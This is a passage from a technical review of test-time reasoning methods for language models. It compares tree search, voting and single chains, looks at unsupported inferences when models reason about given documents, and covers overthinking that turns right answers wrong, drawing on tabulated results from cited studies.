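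Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) had similar results with larger models in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*. They ran beam search on eight open models, including some reasoning models, and ranked partial solutions by the probability the model gave them. On AIME and GPQA Diamond, widening the beam left accuracy flat or lowered it. Both searches scored steps by probability or perplexity, whereas tree-of-thought's evaluator reads each step and rates it. The results are therefore good evidence that a model's confidence in its wording is a poor guide for search, but much weaker evidence against tree-of-thought itself.

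Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found clearer evidence of consistent overrating in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They trained an evaluator for a version of Google's PaLM 2 model and used it on MATH-500 in two ways. In beam search it scored every step, and in best-of-N it chose among complete solutions. Beam search did much better at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind best-of-N. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. The evaluator evidently gave such solutions high scores. A variant that wrote a few steps ahead before scoring each candidate generally did worst for the amount of computation it used.

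Snell and colleagues then sorted the problems into five levels by how often PaLM 2 solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the third and fourth, it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest, no method made much progress. Their explanation is that the evaluator scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so more search mainly amplifies any misleading features it has learned to reward. On harder problems, the model is much less likely to find a correct solution unaided, so guidance from the evaluator can help.

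Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models and trained evaluators. These are the differences in points between search and sampling on MATH problems, for one of the models and a process reward model as evaluator:

| Finished solutions | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
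|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Search did better than sampling when each method produced one solution and far worse when each produced 32, especially on the harder problems. Much of the conflict with Snell and colleagues comes from the scoring. Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was right, so sampling got full credit even if it couldn't identify the right answer. Snell and colleagues required each method to choose one answer. Counting any right solution suits tasks where final answers can be checked reliably, while requiring one answer is more suitable when they can't.

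Yu and colleagues also matched the number of finished solutions, not tokens. Their search generated eight candidate steps for every branch it kept, so it would have compared even less favourably at equal compute.

To find out what went wrong, they took partial solutions from one of the searches and had the model finish each one several times. A partial solution counted as viable if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the proposer had generated a viable partial solution, but at some step the program pruned every viable one it had because of the evaluator's scores.

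Extra compute can't remove this kind of error. Suppose a program keeps sampling until an evaluator accepts a solution. Each solution is right with probability $p$, and the evaluator accepts all right solutions and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. The accepted solution is then right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so running the program longer doesn't change its accuracy. With $p=0.2$ and $f=0.1$, accuracy is 71%. On a harder problem, with $p=0.02$ and the same evaluator, it is 17%.

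Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a set of unit tests, which check the output in a few cases, then used a larger hidden set to see whether those programs really worked. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the first tests but failed the hidden ones, so several of them couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. When accepting a faulty program was penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because a pass is most likely to be false on the tasks that need many attempts. A model's judgment of a half-finished argument is unlikely to have a higher limit, since these tests were written by people and run on complete programs.

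### Branching only at uncertain steps

One way to reduce the risk of pruning the right branch is to branch less often. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2026) continues a single chain where the next step looks routine and starts a search only where it doesn't. In the simpler version, a model reads the proposed step and rates how logically necessary it is, from 1 to 4. In the other version, the program samples several next steps and continues without branching if at least half of them agree.

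Li reports that the simpler version used 75% to 85% fewer tokens and model calls on GSM8K and MATH-500 and cut running time by a similar amount, often with little or no loss of accuracy. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on 100 problems from each set. ReST-MCTS*, another tree search, uses a trained evaluator.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Running time saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain CoT | 96% | 79% | |
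| Tree-of-thought | 98% | 87% | |
| Tree-of-thought, branching when needed | 97% | 86% | 77–78% |
| ReST-MCTS* | 97% | 87% | |
| ReST-MCTS*, branching when needed | 97% | 88% | 80–82% |

Each point in this table is one problem, so the differences between full and reduced search could easily be due to chance. The table does show that most of the branching was unnecessary on these problems. GSM8K hardly required search, since plain CoT got 96 of 100 problems right.

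The reduction is relative to full tree search, which Li notes is often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler methods. A search that takes 20 times as long as one chain still takes four times as long after an 80% cut. Li also doesn't compare the reduced search with a vote that uses the same amount of compute, so it is unclear whether tree search was needed to gain the eight or so points on MATH-500.

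Results were less consistent with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B. In one setting the simpler version saved only about 40% of tokens and time, and the version based on agreement sometimes used more compute than the full search. Accuracy also depended on the judge. On GSM8K, Llama scored 68% with plain CoT and 80% with ReST-MCTS*. When Llama also decided where to branch, accuracy fell back to 68%. When Qwen3-32B made that decision, accuracy was 76%. Li suggests that weak judges overrate steps, so the chain continues where it should have branched. Branching less often therefore requires fewer judgements, but each one still has to be fairly good.

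### Where search keeps its advantage

An evaluator's errors are worth tolerating if the search still succeeds more often than a single chain. Suppose a problem has ten steps, one wrong step ruins the solution, and the model gets each step right 60% of the time. A single chain then succeeds with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If a search draws three candidates at each step and keeps one, at least one of the three is right 93.6% of the time. With a perfect evaluator, the search therefore succeeds with probability 0.936¹⁰, or 52%.

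This search writes 30 steps and scores 30. If scoring a step takes as much compute as writing one, the model could instead write six complete chains with the same compute, but they would include a right answer only 3.6% of the time. If the evaluator picks a right step 90% of the time when there is one to pick, the search still succeeds in 18% of cases. At 70%, it succeeds in only 1.5% of cases, so the six chains are better if something can recognise the right answer among them.

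If the model instead gets each step right 95% of the time, one chain succeeds 60% of the time. Six chains include a right answer 99.6% of the time, so even a perfect evaluator would add almost nothing.

So tree search helps most when a single pass rarely succeeds, early mistakes rule out a correct answer, and an evaluator can catch those mistakes early. Game of 24 with GPT-4 fits well. Checking finished answers doesn't by itself give search an advantage, because repeated sampling can use the same check. With that check, 100 chains from GPT-3.5 solved more games than its tree search did. The model must also sometimes propose a correct step, which it may seldom have done on Snell and colleagues' hardest problems.

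In their survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues also recommend the method for mathematics and programming tasks with reliable checks. They advise re-ranking or a small vote when the evaluator's scores are only weakly related to correctness, when problems are short or easy, or when evaluation would use most of the compute. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using 20% to 30% of the compute for evaluation.

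Some tasks give an evaluator almost nothing to check at intermediate steps. In *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave models detective cases and other puzzles with missing facts, which the models had to obtain by asking questions. Tree-of-thought prompting brought no consistent improvement, which they attributed partly to unreliable evaluators and partly to poor questions. Each step in these puzzles is a question whose value depends on a reply the evaluator hasn't seen.

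Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small. Today's leading models should be better evaluators, but they also solve far more problems in one pass, so search has less room to improve their results. Some already do part of the evaluator's job within a single chain by checking their own work. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models that checked themselves most gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own solutions.

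## Whether added reasoning stays within what the input says

When the task is to report what a document says, a reasoning step can be sensible, even true, and still be a mistake because the document doesn't support it. In a mathematics problem, by contrast, a bad step usually leads to a wrong number. Methods that generate more reasoning have more chances to introduce unsupported steps, and a vote or search over that reasoning can either remove them or keep them in the final answer.

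### Two ways of going beyond the text

Take a short, made-up incident report:

> At 02:10 the cooling fan in server room B stopped. As a result, the room overheated and the backup server shut down. At 02:40 the company's online shop went offline.

Suppose a text says that a fan's failure led a backup server to shut down and that a shop went offline, but doesn't say what caused the outage. A manager asks a model why the shop went offline. The model might first write that nobody had serviced the fan, which is an unnecessary inference because the text doesn't say this. It might then write that the server's shutdown took the shop down, and conclude that the fan caused the outage. This is an over-extended causal link, since the outage might have been planned maintenance.

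Both additions could be true, and an investigator might want to check them. "The shop may have depended on the backup server" is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is an error to present that dependence as something the incident report establishes.

The over-extended link changes the answer from "the cause isn't stated" to "the fan", so an accuracy test would mark the answer wrong. The remark about servicing can leave the answer unchanged, in which case only someone who compares the chain with the text will notice the error. Mehta's process-faithfulness score wouldn't detect it either, because it doesn't check the chain against the question.

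### More steps, more chances to add something

Suppose each step independently has a 3% chance of adding something the input doesn't support. The probability that a chain of $d$ steps adds nothing unsupported is then $0.97^d$, which is 86% for five steps and 54% for twenty.

The calculation wrongly assumes that steps are independent. Once a chain includes an invented detail, such as the neglected fan, later steps may build on it. Additions then cluster, so for the same average number of them, more chains have none and the rest have more. The rate of additions can also rise with depth. The incident report contains only a handful of facts, and a model that has used them all but keeps writing has to draw its next step from outside the report. If the rate is 3% for the first five steps and 10% for the next fifteen, only 18% of twenty-step chains have no additions. Later steps can also help if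 the model rechecks the report and withdraws an earlier claim.

A shorter chain of reasoning isn't always better, though. If the incident report were 40 pages long, with the fan mentioned on page 3 and the cause of the outage stated on page 31, a model might need several steps to connect them. A chain that stopped early would stay within the text but miss something it contains.

Voting doesn't change the length of each chain, so five separate five-step chains each have the same 86% chance of containing no unsupported steps. Tree search generates several candidates for each step, and the result depends on which ones are kept. With three independent candidates per step and a random choice among them, the rate of unsupported steps stays at 3%. If the evaluator picks an unsupported candidate whenever there is one, the rate rises to 8.7% per step, and only 63% of five-step paths have no unsupported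 steps. Almost every path is free of them if the evaluator picks a supported candidate whenever there is one.

### Why an evaluator may keep an unsupported step

The pruning errors in the last section came from evaluators that discarded good branches. When the input is a document, an evaluator can also mistakenly keep a branch that sounds plausible but goes beyond the text. For example, "The shutdown took the shop offline" connects two events and answers the manager's question, while "The text gives no cause for the outage" looks like a dead end. An evaluator that scores steps by how plausible or promising they seem may well prefer the first, unless its prompt also requires it to identify the sentence that supports the step.

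Models seem to infer causes too readily. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which models had to decide whether one event in a text caused another. They tended to find causal relations where there were none. One explanation the survey offers is that writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely state that two events are unrelated, so training data contains few explicit examples of this.

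A model may also approve too many of the causal links it adds. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), models filled in the missing steps between a cause and an effect, then judged whether each link was causal. They approved most of the links, and models trained to reason did so about as often as the others. The researchers interpret this as a sign of consistency, which is fair because the task was to supply links missing from the source. But an evaluator that approved most added links would be a weak filter when the task is to stay within the source.

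Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering*, found a related problem, which is that a model can become more confident after reading more of its own text without becoming more accurate. They had models break a question into smaller ones, answer those, and then use them to answer the main question. Average confidence in the main answer rose by 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. Their program therefore accepts a revised answer only if its confidence exceeds that of the original by a set margin. They measured confidence in final answers and not the plausibility of single steps, so the result only suggests how a search might go wrong.

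### Union or majority

Suppose a program draws five chains about the same document, and each chain lists the causal links it found. The program has to combine the lists. It could take the union, which keeps every link that appears at least once, or a majority list, which keeps links that appear in at least three of the five. The choice matters a great deal for false links:

| Share of chains that contain the link | In the union of five | In the majority list | In all five |
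|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | almost 100% | 84% | 17% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 94% | 33% |

A false link that appears in 20% of chains enters the union 67% of the time, but the majority list only 6% of the time. If it appears in 70% of chains, the majority list includes it 84% of the time, more often than a single chain would. With 11 chains, the figure rises to 92%. Link-by-link voting therefore has the same weakness as voting on answers, because it tends to remove occasional errors but keep frequent ones.

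The same arithmetic applies to true links. Suppose a document has four stated links, each of which appears in 80% of chains, and ten plausible but false ones, each of which appears in 20%. On average, a single chain lists 3.2 true links and 2 false ones, the union has all 4 true links and 6.7 false ones, and the majority list has 3.8 true and 0.6 false. The majority list is clearly the best here. But a true link that appears in only 40% of chains would usually be missing from the majority list, so someone searching for every possible cause of an accident might prefer the union and check each link by hand.

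Ordinary self-consistency does neither of these things, because it votes on whole answers, and two lists that differ by one link would count as different. Several researchers have adapted voting to work on parts of an answer. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) notes that sampled responses tend to invent different details, and picks the most consistent version of each sentence. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a majority vote for diagrams that a model draws from a text, and requires the result to obey the rules for that kind of diagram.

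However, agreement between samples doesn't show whether a causal link came from the input or from the model's general knowledge. *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases* (2024) asks a model the same causal question in several wordings and uses the amount of agreement to weigh the answer. Agreement is a sensible measure there because the aim is to draw on the model's general knowledge. But if most chains about the incident report blame the fan, they may agree only because overheated servers often take websites down.

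### Clinical notes

The largest body of evidence on reasoning about given texts comes from medicine. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included extracting events, assigning codes, answering questions and writing summaries. Each model answered once directly and once with step-by-step reasoning.

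Reasoning lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest when answering directly, fell from 44.8 to 43.3, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 44.2 to 42.1. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. Weaker models generally lost more.

The loss was also larger where the chains were longer. Wu and colleagues sorted each model's chains on each task into ten groups by length and compared CoT with direct answers on the same items. GPT-4o's relative loss grew from roughly 5% in the shortest group to 15% in the longest. This fits the idea that errors build up with depth but doesn't prove it, because Wu and colleagues didn't set the chain lengths, and the models may have written most on items where their reasoning was going badly anyway.

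For a more direct measure of input fidelity, the researchers extracted the medical concepts from each note and from the chain about it, then compared them. Where the two sets overlapped more, scores were higher and CoT lost less. This is again a correlation, and a chain that uses only concepts from the note can still connect them wrongly.

They also had OpenAI's o3 model look for unsupported claims and omissions in chains from four models, on one task of predicting deaths and two of diagnosing disease:

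| Model | Change in score with CoT, 87 tasks | Unsupported claims, 3 tasks | Omissions, 3 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | −3.5 | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.8 | 23.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.0 | 25.4% | 3.0% |
| MeLLaMA-70B | −3.0 | 27.5% | 87.8% |

GPT-4o made the fewest unsupported claims of the four models but lost the most, so something else probably contributed to the losses. Unsupported claims could still be the main reason, because the columns cover different sets of tasks. Some of the scoring measured word overlap with a reference answer or required every attribute of an event to match, and a change in the form of the answer could lower those scores.

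The percentages probably understate how often the chains made unnecessary inferences. A claim counted as unsupported only if neither the note nor medical knowledge backed it, so a medically sensible guess about the patient could pass. A clinician who reviewed 200 of o3's verdicts confirmed about 97% of the unsupported claims it had flagged, but that figure doesn't show how many it missed. In a typical error found in the clinician's review, a chain treated a past condition as current.

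Wu and colleagues didn't test voting or tree search. A vote might have removed claims that appeared in only a few chains, and a search might have pruned them or made them more common.

### When going beyond the text is the task

Exam questions about diagnosis give a different picture, because the answer isn't in the text. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability in medicine*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 free-response questions from American medical licensing exams, 518 for GPT-3.5 and 498 for GPT-4. They compared an ordinary CoT prompt with four that imitate ways doctors reason:

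| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary CoT | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive (link symptoms to diseases) | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic (work through the physiology) | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis (list candidates, then choose) | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian (update a probability) | 42% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 got only 31% when it answered directly, so ordinary CoT appears to have helped it a lot, though the comparison isn't quite even because the CoT prompts included two worked examples and the direct prompt had none. GPT-3.5 scored 6 points lower with the analytic prompt and 9 points lower with the differential prompt than with ordinary CoT. Both prompts require the model to add material that isn't in the question, such as a list of diseases the patient might have. GPT-3.5 may have handled that material badly, but a list of possible diseases isn't in itself an unsupported claim, and Savage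 and colleagues didn't count unsupported claims for GPT-3.5.

With GPT-4, none of the four prompts differed significantly from ordinary CoT. The study is nearly three years old and is now mainly useful as an early sign that a reasoning structure can hurt one model and make no difference to another. It also includes a check of 100 of GPT-4's diagnostic chains, in which 65% of the chains with wrong answers contained a false statement, compared with 18% of those with right answers. Looking for false statements can therefore help identify wrong answers, but it would have missed about a third of them here.

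### Long documents

Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested whether sampling helps when the input is long. They ran eight models on seven question-answering and summarization datasets, whose average document length ranged from about 3,600 to 18,400 words. Each model produced eight samples, and the baseline was a single greedy answer. Only three of the 56 model-dataset combinations improved significantly, including GPT-4o on questions about scientific papers, where its score rose from 48.2 to 51.5.

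In most of these tests, GPT-4o read the eight samples and picked one, because summaries and free answers rarely match exactly enough for a vote. The only majority vote was on 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long passages, and none of the eight models improved significantly. Allowing for sampling error, GPT-4o lost between 0.3 and 1.7 points, and Llama-3.1-8B lost between 4.3 and 7.8. Some of that loss may come from the randomness of sampling at a higher temperature, which the greedy baseline didn't have, rather than from the vote.

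To find out why sampling helped so little, Byerly and Khashabi gave models up to 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied its position. Models often overlooked that document in certain positions, however the prompt was worded. When they had to identify it and it came last of 30, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases. In one example, seven of the eight samples relied on the first document when the answer was in the last. Going from 8 samples to 16 improved question answering by less than a point and made models worse at identifying the document.

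The program still draws each sample separately, but they all come from a model with the same blind spot, as in the 70% row of the earlier table. Most errors here are failures to find something rather than invented facts or links, but a model that misses the page with the real cause is more likely to have to guess. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle 30 documents much better.

Two other studies compare direct answers, single chains and votes on a given source. In Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's test with research abstracts, voting recovered what the smaller MedGemma model had lost with a single chain. Jang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about long videos. The model scored 68.0% directly, 62.3% with one chain, 67.0% with five votes and 69.0% with forty. In both studies, the final gain over direct answers was about one point.

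### A tree-of-thought prompt for screening speech

*Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* applies the three-experts prompt to a document task. The models read a transcript of someone describing a picture and decided whether the speaker was cognitively impaired. The test set had 71 transcripts. Scores are F1, which combines the share of impaired speakers a model finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right:

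| Model | Direct | Three unnamed experts | Three named specialists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 3B | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The specialists, such as a speech-language pathologist, helped the two larger models and hurt the smallest. The size of the gain for LLaMA 8B is uncertain because its direct score is 0.65 in the paper's abstract but 0.55 in the results section. The researchers stopped each expert after two steps because further steps were often repetitive or uninformative, which is some evidence that these models had nothing more to draw from the transcript.

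Voting had mixed results too. The researchers took a vote over five runs, using worked examples with explanations written by a larger model. On the 50 transcripts used for tuning, voting lowered two models' scores by 0.03 and left the third's unchanged. On the test set at temperature zero, it raised LLaMA 3B's score to 0.72 and lowered Ministral 8B's by 0.01. With so few transcripts, a few changed verdicts could account for most of these differences. Nobody checked whether the simulated experts' remarks about the speaker matched the transcript, and no program scored or pruned the experts' steps.

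### Causal questions where search and voting helped

Shrestha, Malberg and Groh (2025) provide the best counter-evidence in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*. Their questions state which things affect which, give some probabilities, and have yes-or-no answers. They made three versions of 1,000 questions. One used ordinary relations such as smoking and lung cancer, one replaced the effect with something unrelated, such as ice cream sales, and one used nonsense words such as "xacx", where general knowledge is no help and the model has to rely on the text.

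They also built a genuine tree search for these questions. It follows six steps, beginning with extracting the causal relations from the question. At the four steps where models make the most mistakes, GPT-4o proposes three candidates, scores each from 1 to 10, and continues from the best. The "causal chain" in the table uses the same six steps without branching:

| Method, with GPT-4o | Ordinary | Unrelated effect | Nonsense words | All |
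|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | 84.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| Plain CoT | 85.3% | 83.7% | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| Causal chain | 81.1% | 80.2% | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Vote over ten causal chains | 83.5% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Causal tree search | 87.5% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% |

Tree search beat the direct answer by 3.2 points on ordinary questions and by 6.0 on those with nonsense words. If the evaluator had simply favoured whatever sounded familiar, the advantage should have been smallest on nonsense words. Voting over causal chains also helped more on nonsense-word questions than on others. So extra paths can help a model stick to the relations in the text, at least when the question states them explicitly and a fixed procedure leads to the answer.

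The test doesn't show whether the search extracted fewer false links, because it scored only the final yes-or-no answer. The questions also require a lot of calculation. GPT-4o scored 90.8%, higher than with the search, when it wrote a program to do the calculation, so some of the search's gain may come from better arithmetic or a better choice of formula. However, when Shrestha and colleagues sorted 100 of GPT-4o's wrong direct answers by cause, the largest group, 42, came from misreading the causal relations in the question.

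In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) studied voting on questions with several right answers. In a typical question, the model sees a diagram of causes and names a set of variables to adjust for when measuring one effect. For example, if age influences both exercise and heart disease, a study of how exercise affects heart disease has to adjust for age. Often several sets are right, so the votes for right answers are split among them. If four right answers have probability 0.15 each and one wrong answer has probability 0.4, the wrong answer wins the vote even though 60% of samples are right.

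In 226 of the 576 groups of eight samples that included at least one right answer, a wrong answer had the most votes. Voting still beat the first sample for all eight versions of the models the researchers tested, by 1.6 to 7.8 points. They then replaced the vote with a program that checks each sample against the diagram. Across the 1,111 groups where they compared every method, the program scored 42.1%, against about 31% for voting and about 27% for a language model that judged the samples using the same diagram. The program had an advantage, since it applied the same test that decided which answers counted as right. But the language model's poor score even with the diagram fits the worry about plausibility.

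The experiment closest to voting on extracted links comes from Vaidya and colleagues, who turned known causal diagrams into prose, had a model recover them, built one consensus diagram, and used a program to solve the question exactly from it. When the prose explicitly stated links or mechanisms, this gave the right answer in 92.8% and 96.7% of the cases the program could run, compared with 83.7% and 82.4% when every sample was checked against its own diagram. With a natural narrative that included distracting details, the two methods were about equal, at 83.7% and 85.6%. The consensus diagram therefore helped most when the text was explicit, which is also when a model is least likely to add false links.

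Those answer scores don't reflect many of the extraction errors, because a wrong link elsewhere in the diagram often doesn't affect the answer. Over the full set of 240 cases at each level, models recovered the exact diagram 39% of the time from the plainest prose and 6% from the narratives. These errors still matter to someone who wants the diagram itself, such as an accident investigator.

Extra reasoning can also reduce false causal links without branching. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (2025) breaks "did A cause B?" into separate questions, including whether A came first, whether A was enough to bring about B, and whether B needed A. It combines the answers and reports fewer false positives. In the incident report, the server shut down before the shop went offline, so the first check would pass, but the other two should make a careful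 model doubt that the shutdown took the shop offline. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, introduce a measure of the rate of false causal links and lower that rate in small models by training them on selected reasoning chains. This result is about training, not prompting, but it suggests that a model can write out its reasoning without inventing causes.

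None of these studies counts unnecessary inferences and over-extended links separately for a single chain, a vote and a tree search on the same documents. No such comparison turned up for causal extraction, narratives or long documents, though one may exist. Comparison is difficult partly because methods vary so much. According to *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (2026), there is no standard way to apply even plain CoT to extracting relations from text. A fair test would use documents in which people had marked every stated link, give each method the same number of tokens, and count the links each method added and missed.

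Without such a test, comparisons of CoT with direct answers are only indirect evidence about branching. The losses on clinical notes are a reason to expect trouble from deeper trees, but a tree search also discards steps, and those results can't show whether it would discard the unsupported ones.

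## Whether longer chains lose answers they had right

A tree search can discard a bad step, but a single chain keeps everything the model has written. The model continues to build on that text even after it has effectively solved the problem, and this overthinking can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that studies repeatedly find that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then declines. That pattern alone doesn't show that longer reasoning replaces right answers with wrong ones, because the longest chains may come from the hardest questions.

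### Forcing an answer partway through

Researchers look for lost answers by cutting a finished chain at successive points and making the model answer from the part before each cut. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) prompt each answer by adding a line in which the model says it suddenly has the answer. Suppose a chain about Henry's bike trip has six steps, the correct answer is 25, and the forced answers after each step are 40, 25, 25, 25, 35 and 35. The second step corrected the answer, and the fifth made it wrong again.

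A forced answer can also be right by luck. Ten independent blind guesses on a four-option question have a 94% chance of including the right answer, so a chain that never worked out the answer could look as if it had found it and then lost it. The real problem is smaller than this, because forced answers from neighbouring cuts are based on mostly the same text and aren't independent. But Caldarella and colleagues took only one answer per cut, and their chains often had more than 100 cuts. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, drew 16 answers at every cut and used the share that were right.

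### How often a right answer disappears

Caldarella and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on text questions. The last column is the share of questions on which some cut gave the right answer but the full chain didn't:

| Model | Questions | No reasoning | Full chain | Stopped at first right answer | Right answer lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
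| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Lucky guesses are a poor explanation for the AIME losses, because the answers are whole numbers up to 999. But the AIME percentages can't come from one run over all 30 problems. The smallest problem counts that fit are 12 for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1, which would make the losses four and six problems. In every row, the full chain still did far better than no reasoning.

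Guan and colleagues' measurement is much larger. They drew 16 chains for each of 963 questions from six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For every chain they found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy and compared it with the end:

| Questions | Accuracy lost after the best cut | Thinking tokens after the best cut |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 1.8 points | 79% |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 4.9 points | 57% |
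| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 12.4 points | 60% |
| GPQA Diamond | 17.0 points | 61% |
| Average | 9.0 points | 64% |

The chains on MATH-500 had the most unnecessary text but lost correct answers least often, so a lot of unnecessary text at the end of a chain isn't a sign that it will lose a correct answer.

The average loss of 9 points is probably too high, because the cut that scores best does so partly by luck. Suppose a chain has a 50% chance of giving the right answer at every one of 20 cuts, so that nothing is lost. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will look about 73% accurate, and the chain will seem to lose 23 points by the end. When Guan and colleagues varied the number of answers per cut, the average loss fell steadily from 11.1 points with four answers to 9.0 with 16, so it would presumably fall further with more.

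Another of their calculations is less exposed to this. They chose the best token limit for each question and applied it to all 16 chains, so each limit is based on 256 answers. Accuracy was then about 76%, compared with 72.3% for the full chains and about 81% when they chose the best stopping point separately for each chain. The 76% figure still uses hindsight, and it misses losses that happen at different points in different chains, but a gain of about four points seems a safer estimate than nine. With no thinking at all, the same models scored 36%.

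Most late steps did not change accuracy. Among those that did, drops became more common relative to gains as the chains went on, and in some late stretches drops outnumbered gains.

### Setting the length from outside

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length directly. If the model tried to finish early, their program added the word "Wait" so that it would continue, and when the chain reached a set limit, the program made it answer. These are the scores of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model:

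| Token limit | AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 48.2% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 53.1% |

The initial rise in scores is much better established than the later fall. There are 60 AIME problems, so the last drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem. On GPQA Diamond, the score peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens, then fell by five questions out of 198.

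Zhou and colleagues also counted answers that changed as the token limit grew, and report that harmful changes outnumber helpful ones from about 7,000 tokens. These counts can't be right as described, because from 12,000 tokens on they list 24 changes to a right answer and 79 to a wrong one on AIME. That would be a net loss of 55 problems out of 60, but the accuracy figures fall by about half a problem. Their reading of 80 individual cases is more useful. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected a right answer. On one counting problem, its output had the correct answer of 220 at 4,000 tokens, then raised a possible overcount and ended on 198. In ten other cases, the text had become repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason.

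The best limit depended heavily on difficulty. On MATH-500, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest, so any single limit would be too long for some questions and too short for others. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length made little difference on questions a model nearly always solved, and that changing it did not help on questions the model almost never solved. Accuracy depended on length mainly for the questions in between, where it was highest for chains of about average length or a little shorter.

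Answer format may matter too. Caldarella and colleagues tested five models on questions about images and found that they lost right answers at a rate of 24% on free-form questions and 11% on multiple-choice ones. They take this as evidence against lucky guesses as the explanation, since lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions. The argument is fair, but the free-form questions may also have been harder. Free-form questions also came out worse in their text-only tests, but those compared free-form questions from AIME with multiple-choice questions from GPQA, so the effect of format can't be separated from that of subject.

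### Stopping early doesn't cure it

If models talk themselves out of right answers, an obvious remedy is to let them talk less. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping a chain once its forced answer had stayed the same for several steps in a row:

| Stop after | Average steps | Accuracy | Right answer lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural end | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| Five unchanged answers | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
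| Two unchanged answers | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

Stopping each chain once its answer had stayed unchanged for five steps made the chains much shorter, but more of them reached the right answer and then ended on a wrong one. A wrong answer can stay unchanged that long as easily as a right one, and some of the chains that were cut off would have recovered.

They also compared a model trained to reason at length with one trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning. The second model wrote less than half as many steps, had nearly the same accuracy, and lost 8.6% of answers, compared with 11.1% for the first. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

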